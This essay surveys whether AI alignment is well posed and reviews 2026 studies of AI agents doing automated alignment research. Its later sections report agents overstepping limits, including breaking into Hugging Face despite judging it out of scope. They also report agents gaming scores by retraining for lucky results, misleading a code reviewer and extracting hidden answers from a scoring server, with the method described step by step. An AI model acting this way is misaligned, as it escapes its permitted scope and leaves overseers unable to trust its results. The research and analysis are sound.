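In a more realistic model, people choose better options more often but not always. Under a common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ measures how random the person's choices are. If someone orders tea three times out of four and coffee otherwise, the reward for tea is higher than the reward for coffee by λ × ln 3, or about 1.1λ. This rules out a reward of zero for both, which would predict equal numbers of each. But rewards of 1.1λ for tea and 0 for coffee fit these choices just as well as rewards of 101.1λ and 100λ. If we don't know λ,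 we also can't tell how much more the person values tea. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states that nobody can recover a unique reward under any of three standard models, one with perfect choices and two with random ones.

The ambiguity is larger and more important when a person makes a series of choices. Suppose a man turns left at the crossroads every morning, towards a bakery, and that a reward one step later is worth 0.9 of the same reward now. One explanation is that he gets a reward of 1 for being in the bakery. Another is that he gets 0.9 for turning left and nothing for being in the bakery. Both make turning left worth 0.9 and turning right worth nothing, so they predict the same behaviour. If the bakery moves to the street on the right, an assistant that accepts the first explanation will send him right, while one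 that accepts the second will still send him left.

The same method works for any function Φ that gives a number to each state. At every step, 0.9 × Φ(next state) is added to the reward and Φ(current state) is subtracted. In the discounted sum over all steps, the number added on arriving at a state cancels when the person leaves it, and only −Φ(starting state) remains. This remainder is the same whatever the person does, so the best way of acting does not change. In the bakery example, Φ is 1 for the bakery and 0 elsewhere. The numbers cancel only as long as each action leads where it used to, so the two explanations predict different behavior when the bakery moves.

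*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that could produce a given pattern of noisy choices, one for each way of assigning a number to every situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that, in their model, this is essentially the only ambiguity left when we know how random the choices are and how actions affect the world. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings and adds that the reward can also be changed freely for situations that never occur. This matters for alignment because powerful AI systems could well put people in situations that nobody has faced before.

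If the AI system only has to do what the person already does, in the same surroundings, it does not matter which of the candidate rewards it finds, because they all lead to the same behaviour. The choice matters when the system uses the reward in new surroundings or with abilities that the person lacks.

Researchers have several ways to choose among the rewards:

- Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, under which nothing beats anything.
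- Another option is to assume that the reward has a simple structure, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* does.
- One can also fix part of the reward by convention, much as we set sea level to zero to measure the height of mountains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this and then computes the rest efficiently.
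- An observer can watch the same person in different surroundings. Someone who sees the man go to the bakery on both streets will know that he cares about the bakery. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof from 2022 that if the surroundings differ enough, the inferred reward will work in new ones even when it is not fully determined.

Watching people in different surroundings is the most useful of these because it adds evidence, while the others add an assumption that may be reasonable but could be wrong about a particular person. It still doesn't show whether the man goes to the bakery because he likes it or because he cannot resist cake.

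*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* explains why behaviour alone won't reveal such an error. As long as a person sometimes chooses each option, some reward always makes their choices fit the noisy model. The method therefore always returns an answer, but if the model is wrong about how people choose, that answer may not be what the person wants. For the smoker, it would report that she values cigarettes. An AI system could ask her what she wants, as the robot in the assistance game can, but it would then have to decide how far to believe her when she says she wants to stop and buys another packet the next day.

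## Can alignment have a well-posed statement at all?

Each definition of alignment leaves something unspecified, such as what the person wants, the verifier V or the numbers in θ. Some critics think that nobody could specify it. Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence makes the broadest case in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026). He argues that alignment has no unique and stable target. If people chose a target anyway, nobody could guarantee in general that an AI system would meet it, and a system that did could still contribute to serious harm. Only the first of these claims implies that alignment is ill posed, because the other two assume that there is a target.

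### Whose values, and when

Großmann sees three problems in specifying a target. The normative problem is deciding what the target ought to be. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. The dynamic problem is that the target changes over time.

The normative problem comes up even in small technical projects. Großmann cites a 2016 project to remove bias from a program's representations of words. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge that the first link is a harmful stereotype and the second is part of what the word means.

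Taking a vote doesn't always help. Suppose three people have to decide whether a website should remove an offensive post, label it or leave it alone:

- Ann prefers removing to labelling, and labelling to leaving.
- Ben prefers labelling to leaving, and leaving to removing.
- Cem prefers leaving to removing, and removing to labelling.

Ann and Cem prefer removing to labelling, Ann and Ben prefer labelling to leaving, and Ben and Cem prefer leaving to removing. Whatever the website does, two of the three would prefer something else, so "what most people prefer" doesn't identify any option. This is the same problem as with the pecking order. Whether a majority view exists depends on people's particular preferences. If Cem ranked labelling first instead, labelling would beat both alternatives.

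Großmann illustrates the epistemic problem with a drug company that asks an AI system to improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but later a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, and the knowledge becomes dangerous. If we judge alignment by consequences, whether the system was right to help depends on a fact that nobody knew. That ignorance makes the question hard to answer, but not ill posed. We can also easily avoid the problem in this example by judging an AI system by what it could have known at the time, as courts do when they judge people for negligence.

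The dynamic problem is more serious because AI systems can change people's values, which Großmann calls performative target shift. Changing values alone would not be a difficulty, since "do what the user wants today" has an answer every day, even if the answer is different next year. But people who deal with AI systems all the time may come to accept that these systems make more decisions by themselves, and a system that does so would then pass a test it would once have failed.

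Suppose developers want most users to approve of a shopping assistant, and 40 out of 100 approve of its habit of buying things without asking. The developers can make the assistant ask first, or the assistant can persuade 11 more users that being asked is a nuisance. Both outcomes meet the stated goal, but they are incompatible, and the goal provides no basis for choosing between them. The problem is therefore ill-posed in the sense adapted from Hadamard.

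The developers could remove the ambiguity by using the values that people held before the assistant's release, but the system would then be stuck with those values. A system built this way several decades ago would still reflect the views of that time on gender and sexuality. The developers could also allow changes of mind that come about in acceptable ways, but then they would have to say which kinds of persuasion are acceptable. A narrower rule, such as a spending limit of $100, largely avoids this problem because it stays the same when users change their minds. The problem would return, though, if the assistant could persuade users to rewrite the rule.

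### Facts, values and the specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, criticizes every method that tries to capture human values in a formal object, such as a reward function or a written list of principles, and then trains a system to pursue it. The argument combines three older problems in philosophy.

One is David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be the case from facts alone. Someone who prefers one AI answer to another may be expressing a moral conviction or a passing whim, and the record looks the same either way, as it did with the smoker's purchases. Collecting more records of what people chose wouldn't show what they should have chosen.

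This proves that data about behaviour cannot settle what is good. It is a strong objection to defining alignment as whatever leads to good outcomes, if developers hope to infer what is good from the data. It is weaker against intent alignment, because what an employer wants is a fact about her, even if it is hard to discover. Spizzirri anticipates part of this reply, arguing that assuming a person has a utility function (a function that gives every outcome a score) is a moral commitment disguised as a modelling choice. That may be true, but ordinary engineering depends on similar commitments. Somebody has to decide how small the risk of a bridge collapsing should be, which cannot be determined by measuring steel, and engineers can then test the design against that limit.

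The argument's other source is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common scale. A utility function ranks every outcome against every other, so if Berlin is right, no utility function can represent human values completely. Developers could instead score each value separately. Suppose one moderation policy scores 8 for free expression and 3 for safety, a second scores 5 and 6, and a third scores 4 and 5. Developers can discard the third because it is worse than the second on both values, but the scores don't determine which of the other two to choose.

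Spizzirri replies that a system has to act, so it has to pick one policy. It can use hidden weights, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions. This is a good argument against a single best policy. But a solution test only has to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, so it can accept both remaining policies. If the company announces in advance that either will do, its problem is well posed. People who care much more about safety than about free expression may object to the announcement.

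The last part of the trap is that the words people use to state their values can become ambiguous as systems become more capable. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to write clear and convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful. Nobody had needed to choose between the two before, and the people rating the explanations can't reliably tell which ones are faithful. The meaning of "consent" can become unclear in a similar way if users approve of whatever an assistant suggests because its training has made it good at winning their trust.

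Unlike the points about Hume and Berlin, this one also affects narrow targets. A rule that the user must press a button before the assistant spends money is still exact, and a program can still check whether the assistant obeyed it. The problem therefore remains well posed, but solving it no longer achieves what people wanted from the rule.

Spizzirri also argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Learning values from data works only if people's choices converge, which plural values prevent. Weighting conflicting values requires reasons that data cannot supply. Both assume that the concepts will stay the same. Spizzirri argues that regular updates would not help, because the system's own effects keep changing the target, and rules for resolving conflicts between values are themselves values that people dispute. Even if there were objective moral truths, nobody would know when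 a specification had captured them, which is Meno's recognition problem.

Spizzirri calls the specification of values ill posed only "as a complete solution to alignment" and accepts that current training methods make systems more helpful and less harmful. Partial specifications that people keep revising may also work in practice. Spizzirri would rather create conditions in which a system develops values through interaction, as children do, but admits that it would be at least as hard to verify that such values were genuine. So this alternative also lacks a test for whether the problem has been solved.

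### Is alignment a wicked problem?

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) contrasted "wicked" problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation, analysing a chemical compound or forcing checkmate in five moves. In a tame problem, the task is clear, and so is whether it has been completed. Rittel and Webber thought that nearly all public policy problems are wicked, and listed ten properties of such problems. Five of these matter most for alignment.

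**There is no definitive formulation.** To describe a wicked problem fully, one already needs an idea of the solution. If low skills cause poverty, for example, the problem is education, and if poor health causes it, the problem is medical care. Alignment in the broad sense has this property, because people who worry about AI takeover and people who worry about social division would collect different evidence and try different remedies.

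**There is no stopping rule.** A planner, like Goel's designer, decides when to stop, for reasons such as running out of time, money or patience.

**Answers are good or bad, not true or false.** Many people have a right to judge them, and their judgements vary with their interests and values.

**There is no final test.** The consequences of a new motorway or school curriculum spread for decades, and later harms may outweigh the early benefits.

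**Every attempt counts.** Nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then remove it without a trace. The release of a powerful AI system can't be fully undone either, but most alignment research can, because researchers can train a small model, examine it and delete it.

The position paper *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026) recommends asking how wicked a problem is, and in what respects, instead of treating wickedness as all or nothing. Comparing the broad goal of alignment with a narrow one shows why this is useful.

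| Property | Making AI systems act as human values require | Keeping an agent to a list of approved actions |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | Yes | No, because the list is the formulation |
| No stopping rule | Yes | Not for checking a finished run, but testers can always look for new ways to make the agent break the rules |
| Good or bad, not true or false | Yes | No, because an action is on the list or it isn't |
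| No final test | Yes, because effects on society continue | A complete record of the agent's actions settles whether it kept to the list, but not whether the list was a good one |
| Every attempt counts | Once a powerful system is in use | Only outside a sealed test environment |

Writing the list may still be a wicked problem. Rittel and Webber argue that mathematical optimisation is useful only after somebody has decided which solutions to consider and how to measure performance. They thought making these decisions was the wicked part, and probably more important than the search that follows. They also thought it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem too early. A laboratory would do this if it replaced "make the system honest" with a high score on an honesty benchmark and then forgot that the two differ.

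*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) applies a similar test to ten broad challenges for AI. It classifies challenges as less wicked if people could test their solutions, and as better candidates for the label if they directly involve human values. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the label to the task of controlling a process in which AI systems do AI research and build ever more capable successors. It calls this task wicked because the requirements are hard to define completely, each attempted solution changes the problem, and nobody can fully test a safeguard beforehand. This is a reason for caution about automated alignment research, since a safeguard that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, but it doesn't show that every task within such a process is wicked.

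Others conclude that "solving" alignment is the wrong goal. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a 2025 forum post, compares alignment with marriage, parenting and international relations, which people have to keep working at. Travis LaCroix also uses the phrase "category mistake" in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. On his view, a system is aligned only to some degree and only with particular people, so the useful question is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. That question can have a definite answer once somebody specifies the people and the degree, just as an engineer can show that a particular bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry without "solving" bridge safety.

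### What the undecidability results prove

Großmann's claim that nobody can guarantee alignment draws on the theory of computation. The most general result is Rice's theorem of 1953. It shows that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that the theorem does not cover facts about a program's description, such as its length. But safety depends on what a system does, so the theorem applies to it.

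The proof builds on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given AI system would ever delete its user's files. For any program P and any input, we could write a system that simulates P on that input and then deletes the files. This system deletes the files if P stops and never reaches that step if P runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input. No procedure can do that, so no such checker exists.

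Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to alignment in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a "judge", a program that decides whether a single output is acceptable, much as the verifier V does for a whole history. They show that even with a perfect judge, no program can decide for every AI system whether the judge would accept all its outputs.

The proof needs the judge because "aligned" would otherwise be too vague to prove anything about, as "a good house" is. So the undecidability results do not support the claim that alignment is ill posed. They show that there is no general solution to a version of the problem in which somebody has already settled what counts as a right answer. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a search could find a counterexample but might never end.

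Rice's theorem, like the halting result, rules out only a general method that works for all programs on machines with unlimited memory. It also applies to whether a program sorts lists correctly, yet a computer science student can prove that a particular sorting program does.

Real computers have limited memory, and real systems accept inputs of limited length. Melo and colleagues point out that if inputs have L bits and the system always stops, one can decide the question by trying all 2^L inputs. This is rarely practical. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 800 bits, so there are more than 10^240 possible messages, far more than Minsky's figure for a full search of chess.

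Cleverer methods than trying every input also have limits. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that checking an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program, and NP-hard for feedforward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers. NP-hard means that a method that was fast for every such network would also give fast solutions to many famous problems for which nobody has found one. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, and that particular systems or properties may be easy to verify.

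### Building from parts already proved safe

Developers also do not have to judge every possible AI system, because they choose which one to build. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest starting with components proven to have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, each layer of a feedforward network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers always halts.

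Another of their designs puts a filter after the model. The judge examines each output, and if it rejects one, the filter sends a harmless standard reply instead. Every output the system sends therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the model produced. This requires only that the model and the judge always stop. The filter adds computation, and a system that often gives the standard reply may not be very useful.

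Both designs are sound, but neither supplies the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Großmann's normative problem therefore remains even in a design that has dealt with the undecidability.

It is also unclear which properties of the parts carry over when people combine them into a larger system. Melo and colleagues note that a language model that always stops can become an agent that never does if a program keeps feeding its output back in. They would fix this by limiting the number of steps. Großmann claims more generally that alignment does not "compose", so a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a group. He cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, though he acknowledges that such studies do not establish that the single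 agents were fully aligned to begin with. There are proofs that certain ways of combining parts preserve properties like stopping, but there is no prospect yet of a comparable list of safe operations for honesty.

Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection, that checking a finite system tells us only about its current version. If the system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine in advance whether the next version will keep the property, because Rice's theorem applies to that question about behaviour too. A certificate remains valid only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that such a system is no longer general.

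Developers could respond by checking every new version before it runs, or by accepting only changes that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as permanent sacrifices because they slow the system down, restrict how it can change or weaken the guarantee. That seems right, and it would matter for AI systems that design their successors. But developers could still check the system despite these drawbacks, so the argument doesn't show that the question has no answer.

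### Agreeing on a procedure

If people can't agree on values, they might agree on how to choose them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) proposes more specifically that AI systems should follow the principles that a fair process produces. It argues that neither human intentions nor the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives complete guidance for systems that deal with many people at once, or a proper justification to the people those systems affect.

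Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one set of values is correct, but replies that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Spizzirri similarly objects to rules for resolving conflicts because people can argue about the rules too.

However, moving a problem can be progress. Two children who cannot agree on how to share a cake may both accept that one cuts and the other chooses. Similarly, people often accept election results they dislike because they accept the voting process. If the people concerned agree on a process for choosing principles, they have a clear way to test a set of principles, by checking whether that process produced it.

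Such agreement is harder to get when a system has users all over the world. Somebody has to decide who takes part, and whether a majority is enough or everyone has to consent. As LaCroix points out, the more people's values one includes, the less they have in common, until only words like "justice" and "welfare" remain. These are too abstract to serve as an objective.

Agreed principles also have to be applied to cases. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the examples people label to train AI systems. The system then makes judgements that nobody wrote down. Razeghi adds that many of these judgements appear only in the system's replies in actual use, so an audit of a prepared collection of texts can miss them. Gabriel and Keeling believe that a fair process can produce a complete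 set of principles that adjusts to context. If it cannot, part of the alignment target will remain unspecified even after everyone has accepted the process.

### Narrower targets and clear cases

Großmann accepts that developers can specify a target for some narrow tasks, for example by restricting an agent to approved actions, and that these problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. LaCroix considers AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a tractable case because its goal is easy to formalise and few people have a direct stake in how it behaves. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, work in more settings and affect more kinds of people, though he presents this as a structural claim and not a theorem.

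A clear target does not guarantee that a system will keep to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent from the investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same, so they should continue. Better wording would not have prevented this, because the agent correctly judged that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway. The failure was in getting the system to pursue the target.

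This case was easy to classify, and many of the most worrying cases probably are too. People can start fixing a target in advance, as Großmann recommends, by listing the cases they already agree on, such as Carlsmith's flagrant ones. People who disagree about how to moderate a website still agree that an AI system should not kill its users. A commenter on the forum post about category mistakes similarly points out that most societies let adults decide for themselves unless they would significantly harm others, which gives a rough answer to whom an AI system should obey.

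Approximate definitions like these can fail when a system is strongly optimised to satisfy them. Most people get by with a loose idea of theft because they aren't looking for acts it fails to cover, but training can amount to a search for such acts. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers optimised AI systems against a proxy for the true score. As they optimised harder, the true score first rose and then fell. An approximate definition is therefore probably safer as a limit on a system with another goal than as the goal itself.

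The objections about guarantees also apply to a narrow target such as "never leaves the approved list". This target describes behaviour, so Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all systems. Developers can often avoid this problem by having a separate program block every action that is not on the list. When they can't, they have to rely on tests, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains why ordinary tests are weak evidence. Most AI research shows what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do, even deliberately. The paper recommends treating each claim of safety as a conjecture and trying hard to refute it. On this view, a score of 99.9 per cent matters less than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. Großmann adds that rare failures build up. If an agent breaks its limits once in a million actions and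 its copies together take 50 million actions a day, there will be about 50 violations daily.

Meeting a narrow target may also leave the larger danger in place. In one of Großmann's examples, a small group of hackers gives up on an attack because the victim uses unfamiliar software. An AI assistant could explain the software's structure, interpret its logs and adapt the group's code. Each answer might be permissible by itself, but together they would make the attack possible. The assistant's rules can be well posed, and it can obey all of them, yet still help cause the harm they were meant to prevent. The developers may not find out which rule was missing until after the attack.

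## Which parts of alignment research already have a clear test?

Alignment research consists of many smaller tasks, and some of them have a clear test of whether they have been solved, even if alignment as a whole does not. A company that wants AI systems to do the research has good reason to begin with those tasks. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents worked on scored alignment problems, and in both the agents scored well above human researchers. How much these results matter depends on what the scores measure.

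### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, describes crisp tasks as those with clear criteria for success, where experts reliably agree on the right answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

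To test whether a model flatters its users, researchers might write a program that asks it 1,000 factual questions, objects to each correct answer, and counts how often the model gives in. Writing this program is a crisp task, because anyone can run it and check the count. It is a fuzzy task to decide whether a low count means the model will be honest with someone about to invest their savings.

Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost everyone can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the tasks they call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically wrong. In the formula for checkers, this means a high f, and adding reviewers doesn't lower f if they all make the same mistake.

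They argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in research that makes AI more capable. Capability researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent for alignment would be to release a model and watch for harm, so alignment researchers measure proxies instead and have to judge what the results imply.

Even a task with a score can involve many such judgements. An AI agent that tests another model by trying to make it misbehave can count its successes, but it also decides which behaviour to look for, what situation to set up and how to interpret an ambiguous reply.

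Leike wrote on X in April 2026 that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. His post *Alignment is not solved* lists areas where researchers have nevertheless made progress measurable:

- They can score methods for training a strong model with weak supervision by how much of its ability they bring out.
- They can score the models a company releases with automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour and another grades the result.
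- They can score control, meaning safeguards that should work even against an uncooperative model, by having AI systems attack the safeguards.

For other areas, Leike suggests writing a marking scheme and revising it until it is hard to exploit. He also reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems become better than people at some task, the people who train them will sometimes label wrong answers as right, and the systems may learn these mistakes along with the task. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this with existing models. A small model stands in for the people and a larger one for the superhuman system. Researchers train the larger model on labels from the small one, then test it on questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues hope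 the larger model will outperform the small one, a result they call weak-to-strong generalisation.

The score is the performance gap recovered:

(result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "result" is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If these are 60, 75 and 90 per cent, the performance gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the large model made half the gain over the small model that it would have made with correct labels. A value of 0 means the large model does no better than the small one, and a value of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

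The score becomes unreliable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. In the example, a chance error of one percentage point in the result changes the score by about 0.03. If the weak model scored 88 and the ceiling were 90, the same error would change the score by 0.5. The two nearly parallel lines had the same problem, since a small error in one number changed the answer a lot.

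### What nine AI agents achieved

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student had 4 billion. There were three kinds of question: which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a program is correct.

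The agents worked mainly on the chat questions. Each agent proposed ideas and ran experiments in its own sealed environment, and shared findings and code with the others. A separate server kept the correct answers. When an agent submitted predictions, the server returned the performance gap recovered.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Anthropic says the agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour.

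The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these questions in effect served to choose between methods, so 0.97 overestimates how well the best method would do on new questions. Even so, a rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is probably too large for luck alone to explain.

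Most of the agents' ideas were easy to understand. One method, which scored 0.68, first trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then trains it more gently on all of them. Another, which scored 0.75, keeps the examples whose labels best fit how the student groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues found this one "alien", but say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them.

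People still helped by choosing where to start. When each agent began with a different, loosely described research direction, the group improved faster and ended with a higher score. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers. Agents did worse with more detailed guidance, when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

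### How well the methods transferred

A method that works only on the chat questions would be of little use for supervising a superhuman system. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on the maths and programming questions, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming according to NeuronFeed, a news summary site. The other worked on maths but failed on programming because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are much worse there.

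Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and a set of judgements about which replies are more helpful. The improvement was half a point, which is within the range of chance. They suspect that they failed to get a clear enough signal from the model, and they didn't try more elaborate ways of asking it. One attempt with one method is weak evidence about the others, but this is the only test at the scale of a commercial model.

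Transfer is especially important because of the purpose of the research. Leike explained that they chose this problem because progress on it would let AI agents work on fuzzier problems, where people can provide only weak supervision. Nobody can compute the ceiling on those problems, since that requires correct labels. Researchers would have to trust a method because it worked elsewhere, but the results so far show that a method can do very well on one kind of question and fail on another.

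A high score also doesn't show what a model's motives are. The student in these experiments had no reason to hide its abilities, and its teacher was a small language model, whose mistakes may differ from those people make. Performance gap recovered measures how much ability comes through imperfect teaching. In terms of Carlsmith's four conditions, that is relevant to elicitation, but it doesn't show that a system would be safe.

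### How the agents exploited the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher, and Wen and colleagues had predicted none of them:

- On the maths questions, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one.
- The programs came from several language models. The agents worked out which programs came from the same model, and which models were more often right.
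- Some agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gave the right labels without any help from the teacher or the student.
- An agent might train the same method many times with different random starting points, keep the luckiest result, and use it to train the next model.
- The agents could extract correct answers from the scoring server.

To see how the last of these works, suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An agent submits its predictions, changes one answer and submits them again. The score goes up if the new answer is right and down if the old one was. Each further submission can reveal another answer. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

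Wen and colleagues patched the environment, but the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

The problem was clearly defined and the score was calculated exactly. The weakness was in using the score to answer the original question. Lean has a similar weakness when someone translates a conjecture wrongly, but a mathematician can read a one-line statement and notice the error. Anyone checking this test would have had to think of every pattern in thousands of examples that might give an answer away.

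### Ten measurable failings

Chen and colleagues used agents to train existing models out of one failing at a time. They picked ten failings that researchers have studied widely and that a released model could plausibly have. For each failing, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks. A further test, which the agents never saw, measured whether an improvement carried over to something different from those benchmarks.

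| Failing | What counts as failing | How the hidden test differed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | New questions, with the user pushing back repeatedly |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised by a trick | Another family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data the model is processing | The model was using tools |
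| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Unseen games of the same type |
| Deception | Stating what the model privately knows to be false when under pressure | Other incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group affect what the model writes | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
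| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it is inappropriate | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Games that set rewards against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The target models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues left out any pairing of model and failing where the untrained model already scored above 0.9 on a benchmark, since that left little room for improvement. They also left out pairings where it scored below 0.05, because a model that does that badly may simply lack the ability to do the task.

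The score resembles performance gap recovered, but its ceiling is a perfect result on the benchmark. If a model scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method has closed (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5 of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

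On all ten failings, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger and in almost all the automated audits. But the improvement did not generalise when agents worked towards only one benchmark, so the good results depended partly on a diverse set of benchmarks, which people had chosen.

An agent's method also failed if it significantly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But these tests were short, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before it counted. The score for following instructions fell on all ten failings, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and every method still passed. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop on all ten looks like a real decline. This matters for alignment because a model that follows instructions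 less well may also be worse at doing what people want.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose training methods. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failings. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failings. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it in the same way as the agents' methods.

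The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failings, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the agents could see how their methods scored and try again, while the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' reported result is also the best of about 150 methods for each failing, so luck probably inflated it. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

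A fairer reading is that the agents were much better at searching. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. In a separate test, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. This seems to conflict with Wen's finding that starting directions help, but all of these agents had first read the same survey of earlier research, which may have given them enough variety.

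Cheating was rarer than in the weak-to-strong study, or at least harder. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not extract answers by changing one prediction at a time. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked their code before each run, and a monitor read the records afterwards and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent trained the same model again, hoping to score higher by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failing it targeted. These figures include only the cheating the monitor recognised, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

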